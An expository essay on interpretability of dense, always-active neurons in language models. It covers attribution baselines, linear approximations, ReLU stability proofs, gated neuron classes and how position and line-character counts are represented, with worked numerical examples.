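Ablating every neuron in a large model takes too long, so researchers who trace circuits, the small groups of components behind a particular behaviour, use a faster method called attribution. It multiplies the difference between a neuron's activation and a baseline by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the activation. The baseline corresponds to the replacement value in an ablation, and it largely determines whether a dense neuron is included in the circuit.

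*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses two baselines. When each prompt has a counterpart that differs in one respect, such as a singular subject in place of a plural one, the baseline is the neuron's activation on the counterpart. When there are no such pairs, the baseline is zero. Here is what these choices, and a mean baseline, do to the three invented neurons if the gradient is always 0.2:

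| Neuron and input | Activation | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Paired baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, any token | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| B, position 4 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C on e, paired with t | 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| C on t, paired with e | 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.50 |

With a zero baseline, A scores higher than C on t, although A can't distinguish between inputs. C also appears to push the output in the same direction on both characters, but the other two baselines show that it separates them. A paired baseline removes A, but it also removes B because both prompts in a pair have the same length, so it is unsuitable for finding position signals.

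The paper's circuits for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct show the effect of a zero baseline in a real model. The researchers kept every neuron whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest output scores. Twelve neurons appeared in the circuits for every dataset, at many token positions. The researchers removed them by hand because they were "always activated" and seemed to add nothing specific to the task. Each is in a different layer, between layers 2 and 23 of 32, so they are less concentrated in the early layers than the dense neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia. Because they were selected by attribution, they may not include all the dense neurons in the model.

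Removing them was reasonable for readable circuits, but being always active is not enough to justify it, as C is always active too. A mean baseline would have removed the constant neurons automatically and kept those whose variation affects the output. The researchers already had the means, because they test their circuits by setting every neuron outside the circuit to its average. For dense neurons, the zero baseline used for attribution does not match this test. A constant neuron can get a large attribution relative to zero, yet leaving it out of the circuit does not affect the test result, since mean ablation sets it to the value it already has.

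One advantage of a zero baseline is that the attributions in each layer add up to the output being explained. With a mean baseline, they add up only to the difference between that output and a reference value, so the constant parts need a separate entry. Since a bias can be treated as a weight on an input of 1, a single bias node can hold the constant part of every neuron, ā w_out, while each neuron keeps only a(x) − ā.

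The mean is not always the best baseline either. In benchmark results that the paper quotes for Llama 3.1, one attribution method scored 0.15 with mean replacement and 0.08 with paired prompts, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random selection scores 0.74. Those results are for whole attention heads and MLP blocks. For a dense neuron, computing the attribution against both zero and the mean takes little extra work. If the score drops sharply when the baseline changes from zero to the mean, the neuron is a candidate for folding into the bias.

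## Always-active neurons that pass on a linear signal

If mean ablation harms the model, the neuron's variation matters and a bias term cannot replace the neuron. The variation may still be simple, because the neuron may only be passing on a signal already in the residual stream. A ReLU neuron that never switches off always does this, and its weights determine which signal it passes on.

### A rank-one map

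In matrix form, the contribution of a ReLU neuron that never switches off is

(w_out w_inᵀ) x + b_in w_out

Here w_out w_inᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is entry i of w_out times entry j of w_in. Every column is a multiple of w_out, so the matrix has rank one, and its product with any x lies on the same line. Two inputs that differ along w_in get different outputs, so the neuron can carry information about every token without ever switching on or off. An ordinary ReLU neuron outputs zero for every input on which it is off.

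Several such neurons together contribute Ax + c, where A is the sum of their matrices and c is the sum of their constants. The MLP formula has no separate linear term, but always-active neurons can supply one. In GPT-2 medium, x has 1,024 entries, so any linear map needs at most 1,024 of a layer's 4,096 neurons.

Firing frequency gives a rough idea of how close a neuron comes to this ideal. If a ReLU neuron's pre-activation z is normally distributed, the best straight line through its activations, plotted against z, explains this much of their variance:

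| Firing frequency | Mean of z, in standard deviations | Variance explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 73% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 97% |
| 97.7% | 2 | 99.5% |
| 99.87% | 3 | 99.98% |

A good fit is weak evidence on its own, since even a neuron that is off half the time reaches 73%. The few tokens on which a dense neuron switches off could also be the ones that matter. A more direct test is to replace the activation with the fitted line and measure how much the predictions change. If mean ablation makes the predictions worse and this replacement doesn't, the linear account is right for that text. For GELU neurons, the slope has to come from the data, because GELU is slightly steeper than the identity over much of its positive range (its slope is 1.13 near z = 1.4 and 1.01 at z = 3).

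### Proving that a neuron never switches off

Researchers who compress and verify small networks use a stricter standard than firing on every token in a sample. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) defines a ReLU neuron as stably active if its pre-activation is at least zero for every valid input, and as stably inactive if it is at most zero for every valid input. The definition has to be limited to valid inputs because any neuron with nonzero input weights would switch off for some conceivable input. For MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the valid inputs are all 784-pixel images with brightness values between 0 and 1, most of which look nothing like digits.

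The proof consists of finding the neuron's lowest possible pre-activation over that domain. This is hard because the earlier layers contain ReLUs too, each of which may be on or off. Serra and colleagues give each one a switch variable s, which is 0 or 1. If the ReLU has pre-activation y and output a, they require

y = a − t, 0 ≤ a ≤ Ms, 0 ≤ t ≤ M(1 − s)

where M is a number large enough never to limit a or t when they are allowed to be positive. With s = 1, t must be zero, so a = y. With s = 0, a must be zero. Every constraint is now linear apart from the switches, and standard solvers for mixed-integer linear programs can find the exact minimum. If it is zero or more, the neuron is stably active.

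Disproving stability is much easier, since it takes only one input that switches the neuron on and another that switches it off. Serra and colleagues' algorithm therefore starts by running the training set and discarding every neuron that has been both on and off. It then uses the solver to find a valid input that puts as many of the remaining neurons as possible into a state not yet seen, and repeats this until the solver proves that no such input exists. The remaining neurons are stable. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, this was a median of 183 times faster than the previous method. Even so, the largest networks they tested had two layers of 800 neurons or five layers of 100.

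Once a neuron is proven stable, the network can often do without it and still compute exactly the same function on the domain. A stably inactive neuron always outputs zero, so deleting it changes nothing. A stably active neuron is redundant if its input weights are a combination of those of other stably active neurons in the layer. Suppose three of them have input weights w₁, w₂ and 2w₁ − w₂, and input biases 2, 1 and 4. Then

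a₃ = 2a₁ − a₂ + 1

on every valid input. To delete the third neuron, we add 2w_out,₃ to w_out,₁, subtract w_out,₃ from w_out,₂ and add w_out,₃ to b_out. If every neuron in a layer of a plain feedforward network is stable, the whole layer folds into the next one. The normalisation between a transformer's layers prevents that kind of folding, but merging neurons within one MLP block would still be exact.

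Serra and colleagues found negligible exact compression in networks trained without an ℓ1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the weights. With a penalty that left MNIST accuracy unchanged, they could remove about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections in sufficiently large networks. On CIFAR-10 they removed up to 56% of the connections. These totals combine deleted inactive neurons with merged active ones, so we can't infer from them how many neurons were stably active. The totals also exclude any stably active neuron whose input weights were independent of the others', because it couldn't be merged.

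Many more neurons look stable than these proofs would suggest. Using only the training images, Serra and colleagues found that an average of 32% of neurons in MNIST classifiers never changed state, and 41% to 42% in classifiers for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version. Only about 1% of these changed state on the test images. A sample is therefore a good guide to new data of the same kind, but the test images don't include the strange inputs that a proof must also cover. Only a proof can guarantee that a neuron is safe to delete, but a sample is arguably the better standard for understanding what a neuron does on ordinary text, since a neuron that switches off only on noise is linear in practice.

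A crude test can prove that some transformer neurons are always active. Once the learned scale and offset of GPT-2's normalisation step are folded into the neuron's input weights and bias, the normalised input x has a length of at most √1,024 = 32 in the medium model, so w_in · x can't fall below −32 times the length of w_in. A neuron whose input bias is at least 32 times the length of w_in is therefore stably active on every possible text. I expect few neurons to pass, because Tuomi's measurements suggest that most trained networks rely much more on the average vector than on bias parameters. A neuron that fails may still be active on all real text, because real text may never push x in the worst direction. In a very small model, one can check every input instead. With 65 characters and a context of three, there are only 274,625 full contexts.

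### Neurons that are almost always on

A dense neuron that misses a few tokens is not stable, but treating it as linear may introduce little error. In *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) deliberately make this approximation in small networks that approximate chemical processes. They want to find the best inputs to these networks. The solver needs no switch variable for a neuron that never switches, and its running time typically grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs that can switch.

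They call a neuron almost stable if it is in the same state on at least a fraction 1 − ε of sampled inputs, and they chose ε = 0.1 after comparing several values. For a neuron that is almost always on, they raise the input bias until the lowest sampled pre-activation is just above zero, but only if the increase is at most 30% of the sampled pre-activation range. They then subtract the average change in the neuron's output from the next layer's biases.

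Suppose a neuron has a pre-activation of 2 on 95 inputs and −0.5 on the other five. Raising its bias by 0.5 changes its activations from 2 and 0 to 2.5 and 0, an average increase of 0.475. If we subtract that average to correct the mean, the later layers in effect receive 2.025 and −0.475. Replacing the ReLU with the identity function and correcting the mean would give the same two numbers, so the bias shift makes the neuron linear. The error is 0.025 on the 95 inputs and 0.475 on the five where the neuron used to be off. As in mean ablation, a small average can hide a large effect on rare tokens.

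In an example with a randomly initialised network, activating the almost-always-on neurons reduced the number of linear regions from 65 to 44. A linear region is a part of the input space where no ReLU changes state, so the network is exactly linear there, apart from a constant. The accuracy results are for the full method, which also removes neurons that are almost always off and merges similar ones. For a model of biomass gasification with four layers of 30 neurons, trained without a penalty, the share of variance explained fell from 0.9998 to 0.9994. For a two-input mathematical test function, it fell from 0.9997 to 0.9875. Plate and colleagues trace the larger losses to individual networks for which the thresholds were too permissive.

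None of these are language models, where rare inputs are likely to be more varied and more important. But the same procedure is easy to apply to a language model. It involves making the dense neuron linear, correcting its mean, and checking the divergence separately on the tokens where the neuron was originally off.

### Opposed input and output weights

In GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, the weights give more direct evidence about what dense neurons do. Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all of these neurons have nearly opposite input and output weights, as measured by the cosine similarity between w_in and w_out, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network, which is the first three of 12 layers in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M and the first six of 24 in GPT-2 medium.

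The cosine similarities went down to about −0.8. Chance can't explain such values, because two random vectors with 1,024 entries typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero.

To see what such a neuron does, let u be a vector of length 1 and suppose that the weights are exactly opposed, with w_in = αu and w_out = −βu for positive α and β. Ignore the normalisation for now, and let c be the component of the residual stream along u. An always-active neuron then contributes −β(αc + b)u, where b is its input bias, so the new component is

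c′ = c − β(αc + b) = (1 − αβ)c − βb

With αβ = 0.4 and b = 0, a component of 5 becomes 3. The neuron multiplies the component by 0.6 and leaves all other directions unchanged. A later layer could undo this by dividing the component by 0.6, so the neuron weakens the signal without removing the information.

With a nonzero bias, the component moves towards −b/α, the value at which the neuron switches off. If α = 0.5, β = 0.8 and b = 2, this value is −4. A component of 5 becomes 1.4 and a component of −3 becomes −3.4, so the gap between them shrinks from 8 to 4.8, again by a factor of 0.6. As long as αβ is below 1, a single neuron can't move the component past −b/α.

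The combined effect of neurons that share the direction u depends on whether they are in the same layer. Three of them in successive layers, each with αβ = 0.4 and no bias, would reduce a component of 5 to 1.08, since 0.6³ = 0.216. Three in the same layer receive the same input, so their effects add and multiply the component by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which reverses its sign.

This also explains what the ablations from the previous section do to such a neuron. Suppose the component is 5 on half of the tokens and 3 on the rest, and b = 0. The working neuron reduces these values to 3 and 1.8. Zero ablation leaves them at 5 and 3. Mean ablation subtracts 1.6 from both, leaving 3.4 and 1.4, so the average is correct but the gap is 2 instead of 1.2. Harm under mean ablation would therefore show that the model performs better with the smaller gap, not that the neuron had detected anything new.

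Exact opposition is an idealisation. If the cosine between the input and output weights is −0.8, the output weights are −β(0.8u + 0.6v), where v has length 1 and is perpendicular to u. With αβ = 0.4, a component of 5 along u becomes 3.4, rather than the 3 that exact opposition would give, and the component along v falls by 1.2. The neuron weakens the signal along u and adds some of it, with the opposite sign, along v.

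The pattern may arise because these neurons reduce the vector that all tokens share. If b is small, a neuron can only be dense when the average vector μ has a positive component along w_in, and output weights that point opposite to w_in then reduce that component. A first test would be to check whether w_out · μ is negative. Fixing each neuron's activation at its average would then show whether the neurons do anything besides reduce the shared vector.

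The linear account might also explain why few of these neurons have a close counterpart in models trained from other seeds. If k neurons are always active, the rest of the network only receives their sum, Ax + c, and many different sets of k neurons produce the same A. When the ratio β/α is the same for all of them, rotating the whole set into new directions leaves A unchanged, and each new neuron still has opposed weights. Two models could therefore learn the same linear map with neurons that don't match one by one. Measuring how well one model's dense neurons jointly predict the other's would test this.

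However, the weights and frequencies don't establish that these neurons are linear. A GELU neuron whose pre-activation stays between 0 and 0.5 would also have a frequency of 1, even though it operates on the most curved part of the function. You can settle this quickly by recording z. I know of no study that has replaced dense neurons in GPT-2 with their linear fits, or that has repeated the frequency comparison in a newer model.

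### What normalisation changes

The neuron receives a normalised vector but adds its output to the unnormalised stream. Let r be the residual stream, let σ_r be the standard deviation of its entries, and let c now be the component of r along u. If the mean of the entries is zero, x = r/σ_r, so

c′ = (1 − αβ/σ_r)c − βb

With αβ = 0.4 and b = 0, a component of 5 becomes 3 when σ_r = 1, 4 when σ_r = 2 and 1 when σ_r = 0.5. The neuron weakens the signal more on tokens where the stream has a small norm. It is linear in x but not quite linear in r.

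This may help explain why the neurons are in early layers. Tuomi found that the stream in Phi-2 was about five times as long at layer 28 as at layer 2, so the same weights would remove about a fifth as large a share of a component at layer 28. If GPT-2's stream grows similarly, shrinking a component by the same share takes much smaller weights in early layers, and weight decay favours small weights.

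Normalisation also affects the cosine. The normalisation step usually multiplies each entry by a learned scale before the neuron receives it, and Gurnee and colleagues multiply these scales into w_in before comparing it with w_out. For example, if w_in = (1, 1), w_out = (−1, −1) and the scales are 2 and 0.5, the raw cosine is −1. The effective input weights are (2, 0.5), and their cosine with w_out is −0.86. Anyone repeating the comparison should make this adjustment first.

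### Gated neurons

The argument changes for gated neurons, whose activation is Swish(g) × v, with g = w_gate · x and v = w_in · x. When the gate is wide open, Swish(g) is close to g, so the activation is approximately

(w_gate · x)(w_in · x)

This is a product of two linear functions, so it is quadratic. Doubling g from 3 to 6 and v from 2 to 4 raises the activation from 5.7 to 23.9, about four times as much. So a gate that never closes isn't enough to make the neuron linear. Either the gate or v must also be nearly constant.

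If g and v vary independently, we can easily estimate how constant the gate g must be for the activation to be nearly linear in v. Suppose v averages zero with a standard deviation of 1, and g averages 4. If g has a standard deviation of 0.5, a linear function of v explains 98% of the activation's variance. If g has a standard deviation of 2, that share falls to about 80%, although the gate is still open on 97.7% of tokens. Firing frequency measured at the gate would therefore barely distinguish these two neurons.

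Gerstner and Schütze sort gated neurons by how their output weights relate to both sets of input weights. They treat a cosine as clearly different from zero when its absolute value exceeds 0.5, which gives six classes. The counts here are for OLMo-7B-0424, and include neurons whose gate and input weights have an unusual relation for their class:

| Class | Cosine of w_in and w_out | Cosine of w_gate and w_out, ignoring sign | Neurons | Share |
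|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 260 | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | near 0 | 122,347 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 847 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | near 0 | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | near 0 | above 0.5 | 23,942 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | near 0 | near 0 | 192,377 | 54.6% |

A conditional depletion neuron with a steady gate is the closest equivalent to the dense neurons in GPT-2. If g stays at 4 and αβ = 0.1, the neuron reduces a component of 5 to about 3, and one of −5 to about −3. It has no threshold in that direction, so it needs no bias or average vector to stay active on both signs. If the gate varies, the strength of the reduction varies with it. The component of 5 falls only to 4.1 when g = 2, but to 2.0 when g = 6.

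These classes are spread unevenly over the layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of all neurons fall outside the orthogonal output class, but the share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11, where most of these are conditional enrichment neurons. In Yi-6B, conditional enrichment peaks twice, at 68% of neurons in layer 0 and around 25% in each of layers 11 to 17 out of 32. In OLMo-1B, conditional depletion peaks in layer 9 of 16, at 17% of neurons (1,418 of 8,192). In all 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, the newest of which date from 2024, the median cosine of w_in and w_out was positive in the early layers and negative at the end.

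GPT-2 has the reverse order, with its opposed neurons mostly in early layers. So its pattern is a poor guide to where gated models weaken signals, and it may not apply to their dense neurons. Gerstner and Schütze classified neurons from the weights alone, which takes less than a minute per model but doesn't show how often the neurons in each class fire.

A neuron's class doesn't fully determine its behaviour either. Neuron 9634 in layer 31 of OLMo-7B is a depletion neuron for the word "again", and on some inputs it makes that word less likely. But when "again" is only weakly present, the gate input is slightly below zero, where Swish is negative, so the neuron makes "again" more likely. A gated neuron can therefore strengthen a signal on some tokens and weaken it on others with the same weights, so its effect also has to be measured on recorded gate and value inputs.

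## Testing for a position or context-length signal

A linear fit describes how a neuron computes its activation, but not what the activation varies with. Position is the easiest candidate to check because it doesn't require labeling the text. It is also plausible for a dense neuron, since position is available and potentially useful at every token.

### Position, line position and remaining room

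Models such as GPT-2, OPT and Llama use a causal mask in their attention blocks, which stops each token from receiving information about later ones. The activations at token 100 are therefore the same whether the text ends there or continues for another 2,000 tokens. A neuron can reflect how much text has come so far, but it can reflect the total length only if the earlier text indicates it, as a request for a 500-word essay might. Samples of equal length can obscure this limit. If every text has 2,048 tokens, a neuron that tracks position t also correlates perfectly with the number of tokens remaining, 2,048 − t.

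Position can also be measured from more than one starting point. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives the example of a document with lines of at most 50 characters, whose current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". The current position is 42 characters from the last line break but could be any distance from the start of the document. The line has room for 8 more characters, and the next word, "aluminum", needs 10 with its space and full stop, so the line has to break first. Distances from the start of the text, the sentence or the line depend only on text that has already appeared, but the remaining room also depends on the line width, which the model has to infer from earlier lines.

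### The mutual-information test

While looking for dead neurons in OPT, Voita and colleagues noticed some that fired only at the first few positions, whatever the text. They then searched for position neurons by measuring the mutual information between position and firing, or how much knowing the position reduces uncertainty about whether the neuron fires. Let f_t be the share of texts in which the neuron fires at position t, f its overall firing frequency and T the number of positions. The score is

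I = (1/T) Σ_t [ f_t log(f_t / f) + (1 − f_t) log((1 − f_t) / (1 − f)) ]

where 0 log 0 counts as 0. They computed it on encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and code, using texts of 2,048 tokens, and called a neuron positional if its score exceeded 0.05.

Suppose a neuron fires at every position in the first half of each text and nowhere in the second half, so f = 0.5. Then f_t is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, and the bracket is log(1/0.5) = log 2 in both. The score is therefore log 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is the maximum.

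For a neuron that fires on every token, f_t and f are both 1, so every bracket is log 1 = 0 and the score is 0. The score is 0 even if the neuron's activation rises steadily from the first token to the last, as it does for the invented neuron B over its four positions.

Nearly always-active neurons have the same problem. Knowing the position can't remove more uncertainty about whether a neuron fires than there is to begin with, so the score is at most −f log f − (1 − f) log(1 − f). This maximum is 0.056 nats for a neuron that fires on 99% of tokens and 0.047 for one that fires on 99.2%. With natural logarithms, no neuron that fires on more than about 99.1% of tokens can reach the threshold. The test would also miss neurons that fire only at the first 17 of 2,048 positions. These may include some of the neurons that prompted the search. The OPT survey therefore can't show whether OPT has dense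 position neurons.

A quick fix is to count a neuron as "on" when its activation is above its own median rather than zero. B is then off at positions 1 and 2 and on at positions 3 and 4, so it scores log 2. But this still discards most of the information in the activation for little reason.

### Tests on the activation values

The first thing to compute is m(t), the neuron's average activation at position t over many texts, and to plot it. The share of variance that position explains is then

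S = Var(m) / Var(a) = 1 − (average over t of the variance at position t) / Var(a)

Gurnee and colleagues used the same kind of measure in their GPT-2 work for yes-or-no properties, such as whether a token contains a digit. Testing for position uses one group of tokens per position instead of two groups.

A rank correlation between activation and position is useful as well. It measures whether the activation tends to rise or fall along the text, without assuming that it does so in a straight line. These are the results for five invented neurons, in texts where the characters e and t are equally common at every position:

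| Activation at positions 1 to 4 | Mutual information | Rank correlation | Share of variance, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.69 | −0.89 | 1 |
| 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 (neuron B) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5, 1.0, 1.0, 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B plus 0.5 on e, minus 0.5 on t | 0 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 3.0 on e, 0.5 on t (neuron C) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rank correlation misses the U-shaped neuron in the third row and would also miss an oscillating one, but S detects both. The fourth neuron's activation depends on both position and character. Position contributes 0.3125 to its variance and character contributes 0.25, so S is 0.3125/0.5625, or about 0.56.

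The start token can also inflate S, as it does the variance. If neuron A has an outlying value on that token and is constant afterwards, S equals 1, which is another reason to leave the token out.

Small samples inflate S too. With n texts, a neuron whose activation doesn't depend on position gets an S of about 1/n, or 5% for 20 texts. Its mutual information is inflated by about 1/(2n) nats, so with ten texts, such a neuron can reach the 0.05 threshold by chance. To avoid this, we can estimate m(t) on half of the texts and measure how well it predicts activations in the other half.

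Content can also correlate with position because documents tend to open with titles and introductions. A neuron that responds to titles will then look like a position neuron. Starting each sample at a random point in a document removes most of this correlation.

None of these statistics show whether the model uses the position signal. To test this, we can replace each activation with m(t), the average for its position, instead of the overall average. This reduces the squared error in the residual stream from Var(a) ‖w_out‖² to (1 − S) Var(a) ‖w_out‖². If ordinary mean ablation harms the predictions and replacement with m(t) does not, later layers depend on the position part of the activation. The replacement is exact for B but no better than mean ablation for C.

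### Position neurons in OPT and GPT-2

Voita and colleagues sorted OPT's position neurons by how f_t changes with position. Oscillatory neurons switch on and off repeatedly, and the clearest ones fire if and only if the position is in certain ranges. A second group has one range in which the neurons always fire and another in which they never do, typically on either side of a single position. A third group has only one of these two ranges. Such a neuron might fire on every token in one range and depend on the text elsewhere, so it would look dense in a sample that covered only that range. In the last group, the firing frequency depends on position but never stays at 0 or 1.

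Different oscillatory neurons seem to cover different sets of positions. In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, ten of them have similar patterns, each shifted along the text relative to the others. Together they cover all 2,048 positions, and none is redundant. A later layer could estimate the position based on which of the ten are active.

This precision declines with scale. Oscillatory neurons are the most common type in models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, and the larger models have none. From 13 to 66 billion parameters, neurons that reach only one extreme also increasingly replace those that reach both. All of these models use the same kind of position encoding, so larger models evidently rely less on exact position, or encode it in a form that this test can't detect, such as graded activations in dense neurons.

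Voita and colleagues trained their own 125-million-parameter models on a smaller dataset and examined one after 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 batches. Strong position neurons were present at all three points, but oscillatory ones appeared only after 300,000. A second model, trained for 300,000 batches without position encoding, also had many strong position neurons, but none were oscillatory. It relied more on neurons that indicate whether a token's position is above or below some value.

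Gurnee and colleagues applied the same test to GPT-2 medium models trained from five different seeds. They found position neurons with a variety of patterns, concentrated in layers 0 to 2 of 24. This somewhat surprised them, because GPT-2 already adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream at the input, and training could have put the neurons' outputs directly into those vectors.

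Most of GPT-2's dense neurons are in early layers, like the position neurons that Gurnee and colleagues describe, but one finding suggests that they are mostly not the same neurons. The position neurons have close counterparts in models trained from other seeds, and few of the dense neurons do. If a dense neuron's activation depended only on position, it would correlate almost perfectly with any neuron in another model that had the same position profile. Dense neurons could still pass on some position information, mixed with content differently in each model.

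For a neuron in layer 0, the weights partly show how its activation depends on position. The dot product w_in · p_t, where p_t is the learned vector for position t, approximates the neuron's position profile when plotted against t, ignoring normalisation and attention's contribution. Earlier work found that GPT-2's position vectors trace a helix-like shape, so even a purely linear neuron's activation could rise and fall along the text.

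### How position arises without encodings

Position neurons in a model that receives no position information may seem impossible, but the causal mask supplies some. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights sum to 1. If the head attends uniformly to the t tokens so far, each gets a weight of 1/t. Let v₁ be the vector that the head takes from the first token and v̄ the average of the vectors from the others. The output is

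v₁/t + (1 − 1/t) v̄ = v̄ + (v₁ − v̄)/t

If v₁ differs from v̄ in a consistent way, the output has a component that shrinks as 1/t, which any later neuron can use. For example, a neuron whose activation at token t is 1 + 2/t is always on, but its activation falls from 3 at the first token to 1.2 at the tenth and 1.02 at the hundredth, so it would look like a bias over most of a long text.

The signal is precise near the start but much less so later. The difference between 1/10 and 1/11 is about 0.009, but between 1/1,000 and 1/1,001 it is about 0.000001. Heads that attend more strongly to the first token can extend the range. Suppose the first token's attention score is 5 higher than every other token's, so it counts as much as e⁵ ≈ 148 ordinary tokens. Its weight is then 148/(147 + t), which is 0.94 at the tenth token, 0.60 at the hundredth and 0.13 at the thousandth.

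This may explain why the OPT-style model without encodings had no oscillatory neurons. A pre-activation of the form b + α/t crosses zero at most once, so a neuron that reads only this component can be on before some position or after it, but can't alternate. Later layers could combine several such neurons into an oscillating one, so oscillation is harder to produce without encodings but still possible.

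The best-known evidence comes from Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with and without positional encodings and found little difference in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. It was 13.10 without encodings and 13.05 with learned ones, though the best alternative encoding lowered it to 12.51. They then trained a small network to predict each token's position from each layer's output. For the model without encodings, the network's predictions were no better than chance at first, improved within four layers and, by the middle of the model, were about as accurate as for the model with learned encodings. The predictions were also less accurate later in the text, as the 1/t account predicts.

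Haviv and colleagues conjectured that causal attention lets the model estimate how many tokens precede the current one. If so, a model whose tokens can attend in both directions should fail without positional encodings, because every token attends to the same number of others. The bidirectional model they trained had a perplexity of 147 without encodings, against about 4 with any of the three encodings they tried.

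Their evidence that the model uses position is weaker. They shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one, and the average loss on the chosen token rose from about 4 to about 11. But shuffling doesn't change how many tokens precede the chosen one. It does usually change which token comes right before it, so even a model that predicted each token only from the previous one would do worse.

Position information may not come only from uniform attention. The average of t unrelated vectors also has 1/t the variance of a single vector, so the amount of variation is a cue to t. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) proposes a different source, the similarity of nearby embeddings.

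### Models with rotary encodings

Most of this neuron-level evidence concerns models with learned position vectors, which newer models mostly don't use. According to *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025), rotary encoding is now the dominant approach, used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-v3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. It rotates each query and key, the two vectors that an attention head compares, by an angle proportional to the token's position. Position then affects the attention score only through the distance between the two tokens, and the encoding adds nothing to the residual stream. A neuron in the first MLP block therefore has no vector p_t in its input and can get position information only through attention.

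Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured how much position these models nevertheless recover. For each attention head, they fitted the scores with one free parameter for every distance between tokens. They then checked how much more variance the two absolute positions explained. The extra share, averaged over heads, was concentrated near the start of the text:

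| Position of the attending token | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.254 |
| 5–11 | 0.080 | 0.070 | 0.065 |
| 12–24 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.027 |
| 25–49 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| 200–255 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Ruscio and colleagues attribute much of this to the causal mask, because the sum that normalises the attention weights has more terms at later positions. When they removed the mask, the value for the first five positions fell by 62% in Llama, 49% in Mistral and 80% in Qwen. Part of the remainder comes from the first token. In Llama and Mistral, this is always the same start token and can attend only to itself, so its vector at each layer is the same in every text. Replacing its embedding in Llama removed 40% of the remaining value at those positions. The split between the two sources is approximate because the models were trained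 with the mask and may behave unusually without it.

Models that attend in both directions have no causal mask, which also helps explain why they recover so little information about absolute position. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026), a probe for absolute position explained between 6% and 32% of the variance in such a model with rotary encodings, depending on the layer, and up to 99% with absolute encodings. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) finds another source of position in image models with rotary encodings, the edge of the image. It also finds that later blocks can rebuild the position information if earlier blocks lack it.

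These studies examine attention scores and whole residual vectors. There seems to be no published survey of position neurons in the MLP layers of a recent rotary model, so it is unknown whether its dense neurons carry position. The results suggest that a test on such a model should include the first 25 tokens and report them in narrow groups, because an average over thousands of positions would hide the signal. The signal probably won't lie along a single direction, since removing the direction that best predicts position in Llama-3.2-1B reduced the measured effect by only 3%.

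### Counting characters on a line

A neuron can carry a position signal even if its activation doesn't depend on the distance from the start of the text. The clearest example comes from the AI company Anthropic, where Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how its 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model assigned high probability to line breaks in the right places.

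The model's input consists of tokens, so it has to estimate the character count. Several attention heads in the first layer do this together. Each attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output corresponds to the estimated number of tokens so far times the average token length (about four characters), corrected if recent tokens are unusually long or short. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

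A linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 recovers the count with an R² of 0.985. However, the average vectors for the 150 possible counts form a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions. Spacing 150 values along one direction would require either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbouring counts. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues also found ten learned features that each cover a stretch of the curve, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, with wider stretches at higher counts. These features overlap much like the ten neurons in OPT.

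The curve also lets the model compare the count with the line width, which it represents at the line breaks. Some attention heads rotate the two curves so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads therefore attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Together, several heads with different offsets precisely estimate the space left on the line, and later features combine this estimate with the length of the predicted next word.

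Interventions support this account. Zeroing the subspace that contains the count raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, the researchers subtracted the average vector for a count of 42 and added the average for another count, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. Making this change only within the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model predicted a line break.

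For the last intervention, they inserted the characters "@@", which mark the start of a section in some code listings, without changing the line's length. The insertion disrupted the prediction of a line break, and heads that normally attend to the previous line break now attended to "@@" as well. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tested had only a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code or used as separators.

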